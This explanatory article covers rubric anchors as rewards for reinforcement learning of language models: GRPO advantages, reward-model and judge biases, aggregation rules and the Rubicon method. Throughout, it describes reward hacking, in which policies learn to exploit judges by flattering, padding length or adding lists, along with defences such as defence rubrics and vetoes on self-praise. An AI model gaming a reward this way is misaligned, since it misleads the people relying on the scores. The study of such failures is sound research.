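# Rubric anchors as reward signals in reinforcement learning for language models

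## Why open-ended tasks lack a reward

A rubric anchor is a criterion written before training begins. A judge model applies it to a language model's answers, and the verdicts serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning requires a reward, developers use these criteria for tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice, creative writing and scientific explanation.

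Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of examples to copy. The system being trained, here a language model, is called the policy. Given a prompt, the policy assigns probabilities to possible answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and drawing from those probabilities produces a sample. During training, the policy repeatedly samples answers to a prompt, a reward function gives each answer a score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The score is the only measure of quality the optimiser uses, so training does not push the policy to improve any aspect of quality the score leaves out, and it makes irrelevant features more common if they raise the score.

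### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much of the work on rubric rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. One update runs as follows:

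1. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 per question; Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, drew 16.
2. The reward function scores every answer in the group.
3. Each answer receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. The optimiser applies that advantage to every token of the answer. Tokens in above-average answers become more likely and tokens in below-average answers less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of the change, and many runs add a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

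Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change the advantages. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 also give the same advantages, although the answers barely differ in score.

The policy therefore learns only from differences in reward within a group, so a scorer that is equally lenient toward every answer does no harm. But when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems and reported complete collapse in 28–45% of training batches.

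*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size, which is useful for an optimiser. But according to *RAGEN-2* (2026), prompts with little variation in reward get disproportionately noisy updates, because the division enlarges random scoring error along with the real differences. Such error can arise when a model judges an essay, but not when a sum is checked exactly.

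### Tasks that come with a check

For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method, in which a verification function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two common checks. In mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a rule can verify it. In competitive programming, a compiler runs the model's code against prepared test cases. The DeepSeek team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it found that they could be exploited in large-scale training.

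Such checks need a question with a settled answer that a program can recognise. A question about what to do for a parent with chest pain has no such answer. Two good replies may share hardly a sentence, and a reply can correctly name the likely condition but fail to tell the reader to call an ambulance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality as dimensions that matter simultaneously in open-ended answers. Comparing a reply with an answer key measures little of this. Essays have no answer key, and an explanation of why ice floats can be accurate but useless to the child who asked.

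People can often tell a good reply to an open-ended task from a poor one, but there is no way to make that judgement automatically for large numbers of answers. Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical prompts. At 16 answers per prompt, a single pass requires about 320,000 scores. Nobody can prepare these scores in advance, because the policy generates new answers as it changes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the resulting approach, which uses rules wherever a rule can validate the answer and a learned model for questions without a definitive ground truth, such as creative writing.

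### Reward models and overall scores

The older substitute for a check is a reward model, a language model fitted with an output that returns one number for an answer. It learns from human preferences. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one, and training adjusts the scores to predict their choices under the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)

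Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Once trained, the model can score single answers as often as reinforcement learning requires.

A reward model fitted to annotators' choices learns whatever predicts those choices, including features that have little to do with quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal (2023) found that optimising for length accounted for much of the apparent gain from preference-based training. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over models trained only on example answers.

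*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a wider set of features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while holding the rest as steady as they could, then compared the preferences of four reward models and three judge models with those of people. The models favoured the list-formatted version in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they went against the human majority 39.4% of the time. People liked lists too, however, and reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

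The training data is part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two answers had structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from this modest preference to use structure as a shortcut for predicting which answer people will choose.

Developers have since tried to remove the best-known of these biases, with mixed results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard leaderboard, and found length-related bias in all of them. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones had been overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The models' accuracy at picking correct answers also dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. *Reward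 Bias Substitution* (2026) offers one explanation for why such corrections disappoint. Spurious features tend to occur together, so correcting for length can lead training to encourage flattery or a confident tone instead.

A second substitute uses a judge model instead of preference data. The judge, often a general-purpose language model, reads the prompt and the answer and returns one overall grade. Gunjal and colleagues use this method as a baseline called Direct-Likert, in which the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 and the rating, rescaled to 0–1, becomes the reward. The method is easy to set up, and a developer can change the standard by editing the judge's instructions, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons.

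Judge models have biases. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the judges preferred flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Those judges were models from 2024 and 2025 and compared pairs of answers, whereas Direct-Likert grades one answer at a time, so the size of the effect may differ for a current judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits judge models that mark school-level mathematics from instructions alone, even though every question has a correct answer.

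An overall grade also carries little information. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, object that single-number rewards are opaque. A 7 does not show whether an answer lost marks for a factual error or for its tone, which is one motive for replacing the grade with separate verdicts on written criteria. A coarse scale is also a problem under GRPO, because if the judge gives all sixteen answers in a group a 7, the group provides no learning signal, however much the answers differ.

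### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The scores from a reward model or a judge are a proxy reward: the quantity that training maximises, as distinct from the quality it stands for. A simple model in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Under GRPO, the error in this sum that matters most is bias that favours one kind of answer over another, because it pushes the policy in a consistent direction. Bias that raises every answer in a group by the same amount disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. Noise makes individual updates worse but, if it is truly random, has no consistent direction. Suppose two answers have true quality of 0.6 and 0.5, and flattery in the second earns it an extra 0.2. The scores are then 0.6 and 0.7, so the update makes the worse answer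 more likely. Over thousands of prompts, such updates teach the policy to flatter.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. Ordinary optimisation of a flawed score is enough to cause it, without any intent by the policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines the closely related term overoptimisation more narrowly, as the regime in which a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true one.

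Detecting either requires a second measurement, so experimenters use a reference judge, a stronger judge or panel of judges that scores answers only for evaluation. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three models, which they treat as a stronger reference but explicitly not as ground truth. If the training judge's score rises and the reference judge's score does not, hacking is the likely explanation. A bias that both judges share would not separate their scores, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of quality than disagreement is of hacking.

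Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of the gap between proxy reward and true quality for preference reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human graders would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had the gold model label pairs of answers, trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised policies from the GPT-3 series against the proxies. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, peaked and then declined, while the proxy score kept climbing.

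Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from its starting point. Two formulas fitted the curves:

- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(α − β log d)
- for best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n answers from an unchanged policy, gold score = d(α − βd)

The coefficients α and β depend on properties of the proxy, including its size and the amount of data it was trained on. In the best-of-n formula, αd is the gain from optimisation and βd² is the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

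Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence had an effect like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though the paper notes that this result could depend on the training settings. Because the gold model was also a reward model, the curves show how small reward models diverge from a large one, and the coefficients may not describe human judgement.

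Aouad and colleagues revisited the question with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. When the data is the limit, further optimisation does not increase true reward and may reduce it. More data helps only slowly, because doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which in the simplest reading means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula does not apply directly to a judge that works from written instructions, because M is undefined for such a judge.

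This rise and fall has since appeared with rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on a weak judge's verdicts, and its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450, the policy had lost a quarter of its gain.

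## What a rubric anchor is

The term "rubric anchors" comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group, Inclusion AI and Zhejiang University. They trained an open model with 30 billion parameters using rewards based on written criteria, and called the method Rubicon, a contraction of "rubric anchors".

### The parts of a rubric

Huang and colleagues define a rubric as a set of K dimensions, R = {r_1, …, r_K}. Most other papers call a dimension a criterion. Each one has three parts:

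- a description, c_k, of the aspect of the answer to judge
- an ordered set of score levels, l_k,1 to l_k,m, each with a number attached
- a weight, w_k, for its importance relative to the other dimensions

For a question about a parent's chest pain, one dimension might be "urges emergency care". An answer that never mentions emergency care would get 0 points, advice to see a doctor soon would get 1, and a clear instruction to call an ambulance now would get 2. If this dimension has a weight of 5 and tone has a weight of 1, urgency counts for much more than politeness. The judge scores each dimension separately, and an aggregation rule combines the K scores into one reward.

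Shan and Shao define a rubric more loosely, as a set of criteria with optional descriptions of the score levels. Many rubrics have only yes-or-no items, which are easy to add up but coarse. Shan and Shao regard described levels as a compromise between telling answers apart and scoring them consistently.

In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Chen, Han and colleagues classify rubrics by how finely they divide quality. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, while an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no statement. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, like the 1-to-10 grade that Gunjal and colleagues used as a baseline. Chen and colleagues treat holistic rubrics as a forerunner of true rubrics. They also expect criteria to be explicit, organised, separable and verifiable. A criterion is verifiable if evaluators can check it independently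 and reproduce the result, which is the hardest requirement to meet for qualities such as empathy.

### From principles to prompt-specific criteria

Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they turn a marker's private sense of quality into written standards. Researchers later adopted them for training language models.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic wrote general principles and had a language model use them to criticise and compare answers. They then trained a preference model on the comparisons, so the principles affected the reward only indirectly. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used rule-based rewards, which combine written rules about safe behaviour into a score that reinforcement learning uses directly.

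In 2025, several groups began to use separate criteria for each prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues extracted a checklist from every instruction, and Gunjal and colleagues used a separate rubric for each medical or scientific question. Writing such criteria by hand takes a lot of work. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, or about ten per conversation.

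Shan and Shao describe this history in terms of probability. They treat a constitution as a prior over criteria, P(R), which its writers set before seeing any prompt. A prompt-specific rubric is drawn from P(R | x), the distribution once the prompt x is known. On this view, the two are the same kind of object and differ in how much information about the prompt went into them. The notation mainly organises the field, and Shan and Shao say that many of the systems they cover do no Bayesian updating.

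### How the Rubicon team wrote its rubrics

Huang and colleagues report a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics, which they believed was the largest at the time. Human experts wrote some, language models wrote others, and the two worked on the rest in turn. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the team later trained the Qwen model. A rubric may cover a whole dataset, a type of task, or a single prompt.

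The team wrote rubrics first and then found or generated prompts to match. It aimed for criteria that make checking an answer much easier than writing one. Before adding a set of rubrics to the training pipeline, the team tested its effect in ablation studies, which compare training with and without a component.

For writing tasks with strict constraints, the team largely automated the process. They started from a collection of liberal-arts texts labelled by style, tone and audience, and prompted a language model to produce thousands of rubrics. Each rubric paired a writing instruction with a Python function that scores the result. A filter then removed code with invalid syntax and constraints of unsuitable complexity.

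Domain experts first chose the dimensions of the rubrics for creativity and empathy. Annotators then searched the team's data for examples that showed the desired traits. The team used these examples and a set of prepared instructions to generate a range of tasks to go with the rubrics.

The total of 10,000 therefore covers very different kinds of rubric. A function that counts words and an expert's account of empathy each count as one, and there are thousands of the word-counting kind, so the total is a poor measure of how much expert judgement went into the reward. Huang and colleagues found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

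### What "anchor" means

Huang and colleagues define "rubric" formally but use "anchor" as a metaphor. They describe rubrics as "explicit anchors" that guide a model toward a chosen style and away from a preachy or artificial tone. In this sense, an anchor is a written criterion that the output should meet.

Psychologists use "anchor" in an older and narrower sense. On a behaviourally anchored scale, the anchors are descriptions of conduct attached to particular points. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) developed scales for rating engineers and credited the format to Smith and Kendall, who had proposed it in 1963. A low point on a scale for engineers might read "reports a fault only when asked", and a high one "reports a fault and proposes a repair". Like the score levels in Rubicon's definition, these anchors tie a number to something the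 rater can observe.

Other papers on reinforcement learning use the word differently. In *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an "anchor" is the part of a rubric that can't change. The system edits the other criteria during training but keeps the anchor fixed to stop the policy from drifting too far. In one chemistry example, the anchor gives 1 point for the correct equation, while the editable items, which concern layout and presentation, offer up to 5.5 points before a revision and 4.7 after it. The anchor therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the available points, and its share changes when the editable items are revised.

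An anchor can also be an answer. In *RRC* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues have a reference model write a few answers to each prompt, and a judge compares the policy's answers with them. The more of these anchors an answer beats, the higher its reward. With 16 sampled answers and 4 anchors, the judge makes 64 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair of samples. The anchors set a level of quality to beat, but they don't define what makes an answer good. In *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), the anchor is a frozen copy of the model from the previous round of training, updated at the start of each round.

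These differences matter when weighing evidence. Wang and colleagues report better scores on chat benchmarks, but those gains came from ranking answers against each other, so they aren't evidence that written criteria work. For rubric rewards, the useful definition combines the Rubicon and psychological senses. A rubric anchor is a criterion or described score level, written before training, that the reward is tied to.

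### What "fixed" means

Calling a rubric "fixed" can mean that it is static, so it doesn't change during a training run, or that it is shared, so it applies to many prompts. A rubric can have either property without the other.

*EvoRS* (2026) compares its method with two static baselines, one with a single rubric for all prompts in a task and one with a separate rubric for each prompt. *EvoRubrics* (2026) calls the physicians' criteria from HealthBench "fixed" because they stay the same throughout training, even though each conversation has its own set. The rubric in *RARE* (2026) is shared across a task but changes during training. AMARIS can revise either a shared rubric or a prompt-specific one.

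Using the same rubric for different prompts affects whether their scores are comparable. *MatrixReward* (2026) points out that explicit criteria alone do not put scores from different prompts on a common numerical scale. A score of 0.7 might be excellent under a demanding rubric and mediocre under a lenient one. GRPO largely avoids this problem because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

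The problem can also arise when developers use scores to choose training data. Huang and colleagues had the base model answer each candidate prompt and kept the prompts whose answers scored in a middle range. They removed high-scoring prompts because the model would learn little from them, and low-scoring ones because the data might be poor. If rubrics differ in strictness, such a filter can discard a hard prompt because a lenient rubric gave its answer a high score.

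Rubicon's rubrics are only partly fixed. The first phase of training used static rubrics and code-based checks, but the team revised its criteria between runs. It collected answers from early runs, looked for suspiciously high rewards, and identified how the policy had learned to exploit the rubrics. It then wrote a defence rubric, which detects and penalises known forms of reward hacking, and applied it in all later stages. The team's system overview also includes a loop in which results from reinforcement learning feed back into the rubrics.

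The final model therefore trained under criteria that people had partly written in response to earlier models' behaviour. Its results are evidence for rubrics that people keep fixed during a run and improve between runs. They can't show how well a rubric would work if it were never revised.

### Three rubrics from Rubicon

The rubrics that Huang and colleagues print range from an exact test to a broad appeal to taste.

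The Python example gives an article 0 unless it is a single passage, and then gives one point if the word "education" appears at least once. This fits the definition, with one criterion, two score levels and no need for weights. It uses no judge model, so the same text always gets the same score. This makes it a verifiable reward of the kind used in mathematics, which Rubicon's definition includes as a special case. But it checks so little that a passage of nonsense containing the word "education" would get full marks.

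The "Soft Rubric" for creativity and empathy asks a judge to score three dimensions:

- "Relational Efficacy" covers whether the answer makes an authentic connection and responds to the user's emotional state.
- "Intellectual Contribution" covers insight and new ways of seeing the problem.
- "Compositional Excellence" covers logical coherence, sophisticated language and rhetorical skill.

It also includes an instruction for the judge to treat formulaic answers as deficient. The printed version refers to a "consolidated scale" but gives no level descriptions or weights, so it has only one of the three parts in the team's own definition. It lists the qualities to consider but leaves the judge to determine what separates a 3 from a 4.

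The "Plain Narrative" rubric is for stories in a simple, restrained voice. It keeps the same three headings but adds eight indicators, such as concrete physical details, understated emotion, and short, plain sentences. A judge scores each heading from 1 to 5 and needs the indicators to interpret the headings, because the same heading can reward different styles. "Compositional Excellence" rewards sophisticated language in the Soft Rubric, but here it favours everyday speech and penalises polished prose.

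Even so, the rubric leaves much to interpretation. Its main test is whether the answer "feels right". Asked "When in your life have you felt the most alive?", the trained model describes a solo trek in the Swiss Alps, with boots on frosty gravel and fingers numb in thick gloves. This satisfies the rubric's call for physical detail. But the answer also includes the line "My body was a symphony of ache" and describes the mountain as a companion in "the act of becoming", which is hard to reconcile with plain sentences and restrained emotion. Huang and colleagues present the answer as an example of the style, but a stricter reader could reasonably give it a 2 for language. The rubric can't settle the disagreement because it describes none of the five score levels.

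### Does "well organised" anchor anything?

Many rubrics contain written criteria such as "the answer is well organised". This criterion directs the judge to structure instead of tone or accuracy, but it does not specify how much organisation is enough, or what kind. *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning*, a note on measurement, warns that people use a scale in their own ways when its categories lack clear, shared definitions. A judge model likewise has to rely on whatever it learned to associate with good organisation.

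The item can still produce a usable reward. Under GRPO, a judge that reliably scores clearer structures higher will push the policy in a good direction, even if nobody can say what a 4 means. But a judge can also reliably reward the wrong feature. If it shares the bias toward lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models, it may in practice treat "well organised" as "contains bullet points", so that the reward depends mostly on the judge's bias and little on the written criterion.

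Describing each level ties the score more closely to the quality it is meant to measure. For medical advice, an item on organisation could give 0 points if the reader has to search for the recommended action, 1 if the action comes first but later steps are out of order, and 2 if the action comes first and the steps follow the order in which the reader must take them. Two judges are more likely to agree on these levels, and bullet points alone no longer earn points. However, the new wording suits only some answers. A letter of condolence can be well organised without recommending any action, which is one reason to write criteria for each prompt.

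A precise criterion can also miss most of what matters. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a small experiment with a prompt that asks for a comprehensive survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. The initial rubric had one item, which required the answer to mention the first paper that proposed the technique. This is far more precise than "well organised", and a judge that knows the paper can check it easily. But an answer that names the paper and contains nothing else of value would still meet the whole rubric.

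## How judgements on criteria become a reward

GRPO needs one reward per answer, so an aggregation rule has to combine the judge's verdicts on separate criteria into a single number. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that the optimiser gets no separate signal for each criterion. A missed criterion affects training only by lowering the total, and the aggregation rule determines by how much.

### One training step

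Suppose the prompt asks for a condolence note to a friend whose father has died, and supplies a few facts about him. The rubric has four yes-or-no criteria:

- "Death": the note acknowledges the death directly (weight 3).
- "Detail": it mentions something particular about the father (weight 2).
- "Help": it offers a specific kind of help (weight 2).
- "Length": it is under 120 words (weight 1).

The policy samples four notes, and the judge checks each note against each criterion, which gives 16 verdicts. The reward for a note is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight, 8. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.153, which gives these advantages:

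| Note | Death (3) | Detail (2) | Help (2) | Length (1) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1.63 |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | yes | yes | no | no | 0.625 | −0.82 |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.625 | −0.82 |

The update makes the tokens of note A more likely and those of C and D less likely. Note B meets three of the four criteria, but its score is exactly the group's average, so it has no effect on the update.

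C and D both earn a reward of 0.625, but C offers no help and runs too long, while D never acknowledges the death. The reward does not show which criteria each note failed, and the advantage applies to the whole note, so the update discourages everything in D, including its offer of help. The policy learns to acknowledge the death only because notes that do so tend to score higher over many groups.

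### The weighted sum

The rewards in the table follow the normalised weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues use:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists properties that a GRPO reward should have. The sum has two of them, since it gives a higher reward for better performance on the rubric and partial credit for partial success.

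Gunjal and colleagues weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls (common errors to avoid) at 0.9. They divide by the total weight to make rewards comparable across prompts. This division has no effect within a GRPO group because only the ratios between weights matter there. Weights of 30, 20, 20 and 10 would therefore give the condolence notes the same advantages.

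Some criteria describe a fault and carry a negative weight. For these, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard version of the formula, which divides by the positive weights alone and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1:

r = clip( Σ w_j c_j / Σ_{w_j > 0} w_j , 0, 1 )

When criteria are summed, points earned on some can offset a penalty on another. One medical rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' paper has positive weights totalling 22 and a pitfall with a weight of −1. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended first dose is only about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. An answer that does the calculation, interprets the test results and uses the patient's data correctly earns 5 + 2 + 3 points. If it then recommends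 the whole dose without a warning, it loses only 1 point, and its reward is 9/22, or about 0.41.

A developer can instead phrase a pitfall positively, such as "avoids misinformation", and award points for meeting it, as Gunjal and colleagues describe doing in their training setup. If the judge's verdicts are the same, the two versions give the same advantages, because avoiding a one-point penalty puts an answer as far ahead as earning a one-point credit. They differ only when totals are clipped at zero. With negative weights, two bad answers with totals of −1 and −3 then both get 0, and the policy no longer learns that the second is worse. *MetaRubric* (2026) also phrases every criterion as a requirement, but subtracts an offset so that avoiding an error earns nothing.

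### Explicit and implicit aggregation

In what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, the judge evaluates each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric with its importance labels, then returns one rating from 1 to 10, as in the Direct-Likert baseline. The judge's instructions are to consider all the criteria together and to give a lower rating when an answer violates several, but they don't specify how to trade one criterion against another.

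Explicit aggregation records how each criterion affected the reward. A developer can see that note D lost three-eighths of its reward for failing to acknowledge the death, and can change that criterion's weight. However, this method requires more judgements. The medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so 16 answers to one prompt need about 120 verdicts, compared with 16 ratings under implicit aggregation.

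Implicit aggregation needs no hand-set weights, and the judge can respond to combinations of faults. It might give note D a 2 because a condolence note that ignores the death fails at its purpose. But the reasons for a rating are harder to check, and the judge has only ten ratings to choose from. Gunjal and colleagues found that the implicit version performed better overall in their experiments.

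Explicit aggregation also produces coarse scores when verdicts are yes or no. The condolence rubric allows 16 patterns of verdicts but only nine different totals. One way to get finer scores is to use the judge's confidence, measured as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

Graded scores can give criteria unequal influence even when their weights are equal, a problem that *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls reward gain imbalance. The gain of a criterion is the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. If a judge is confident about length but hesitant about warmth, the gains might be 0.9 for length and 0.3 for warmth. With equal weights, length would then have three times the influence of warmth.

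Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious remedy, can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter judge and a dataset that includes the correct verdicts, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

### Criteria on which every answer gets the same verdict

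Suppose the condolence rubric has a fifth criterion, politeness, with a weight of 2, and all four notes meet it. The rewards become 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, but the advantages are still 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. If all four notes fail it, the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are the same.

*RuACT* (2026) argues that any criterion with identical verdicts across a group adds the same amount to every reward, which cancels out, and that its weight in the denominator only rescales all the rewards equally. Multiplying the weight on politeness by a hundred would therefore teach the policy nothing about politeness from this group.

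All the answers in a group often receive the same verdict on a criterion. The RuACT team trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues and recorded 122,768 cases of one criterion applied to one group of answers. No answer met the criterion in 25.2% of cases, and every answer met it in 35.7%, so in about three-fifths of cases the criterion gave GRPO no difference between answers to reward. In a separate analysis of several datasets and policies, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found identical verdicts for 52.3–80.5% of criteria.

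*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the cause is almost always a rubric that every answer fully satisfies, rather than one that every answer fails.

If no answer meets a criterion, the model may still be capable of meeting it. In RuACT's test on 100 such pairs of prompt and criterion, stating the criterion in the prompt raised the success rate from 1.1% to 91.3%. RuACT therefore trains the policy without this hint to match the token probabilities it produces with the hint. If every answer meets a criterion, RuACT divides it into narrower "child" criteria that share the original weight. For example, "polite" might become "uses the friend's name" and "avoids telling the friend how to feel". The average score on four medical and scientific benchmarks was 59.1% with RuACT and 56.5% with plain GRPO.

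### Rubicon's four additions

Huang and colleagues use the weighted sum as a baseline and add four refinements: a veto, saturation, interaction between criteria, and reward shaping. They describe these without formulas and don't test them separately, so it is unclear from Rubicon's results which of them helped. Later papers specify similar rules precisely enough to examine.

A veto cancels the whole reward when an answer fails a critical criterion, however well it meets the others. Rubicon applies a veto when a response opens with praise for the user's question or contains praise of the answer itself.

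Suppose condolence note C ends by describing itself as "a heartfelt and well-structured message". The veto sets its reward to 0, and the rewards for A to D become 1, 0.75, 0 and 0.625. The mean falls to 0.59, and the advantages become about 1.10, 0.42, −1.61 and 0.08. Only C broke the rule, but the update changes for every note:

- A gets a weaker push, although it is still the best note.
- B had no effect before, and the update now reinforces it.
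- D goes from discouraged to slightly encouraged, although it still never acknowledges the death.

A mistaken veto would have the same side effects. If all four notes broke the rule, every reward would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier as a veto in tasks that combine images and text. The multiplier is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, and 1 otherwise. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, gives a penalty score only to the dimension in which a non-negotiable criterion is broken, and the other dimensions still count.

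Saturation reduces the reward for improving one dimension past a certain point, so the policy can gain more by improving its weaker dimensions. If empathy were scored from 0 to 10 with a cap at 7, going from 7 to 10 would earn nothing, while going from 3 to 5 on practical help would count in full. Saturation applies only to graded scores, because a yes-or-no criterion has no level above "yes".

Fan and colleagues developed a related rule for their confidence scores. For each group of answers, the rule estimates a typical low score and a typical high score, and clips scores outside that range while keeping the finer differences within it. This sets a common limit on how far any one criterion can separate two answers, which stops one extremely confident verdict from deciding the ranking. Of the methods they compared, this one ranked answers most accurately and gave the best score on a writing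 benchmark when used as the GRPO reward.

Interaction modelling drops the assumption that each criterion contributes independently to the reward. Huang and colleagues allow for pairs of criteria that reinforce each other or conflict. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with criteria that should count only if another condition holds. For example, an answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

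For a criterion with one such condition, they adjust the judge's score p as follows:

adjusted score = p × [q + (1 − q)λ]

Here q is the probability that the condition holds, and λ is the share of the score that remains if it does not. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the condition determines whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose the judge gives the use of evidence a score of 0.9, and correct facts are a strong prerequisite for that criterion. If the facts have a 50% chance of being right, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54.

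Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of three aggregation rules and averaged its scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The plain sum reached 66.4 and their adjusted sum 72.6. A hard version, which removes all credit for dependent criteria when the condition they depend on fails, reached only 64.0. The three rules ranked in the same order on a Llama model. They argue that hard rules are brittle because the judge's verdicts contain errors. This result is only indirect evidence about a veto on the whole reward, because the hard version cancels only the dependent criteria. However, such a veto also depends on error-prone verdicts.

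Rubicon's last addition, reward shaping, uses a non-linear function to widen the differences among high scores, where good answers tend to bunch together. The function has to be non-linear because a linear stretch of the total reward would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. If it cubed the rewards, for example, the condolence notes would get 1, 0.42, 0.24 and 0.24. Note B's advantage would fall from 0 to −0.18, so training would discourage it and reinforce only the note that meets every criterion.

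Yu and colleagues stretch the scores on each criterion before adding them up. In tasks that involve copying text from an image, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. If all the scores in a group are above a pass mark, their rule spreads them linearly from 0.5 to 1, so 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Because this happens before the scores are added, it gives the criterion more influence relative to the others, but it also magnifies any error in the small differences between scores.

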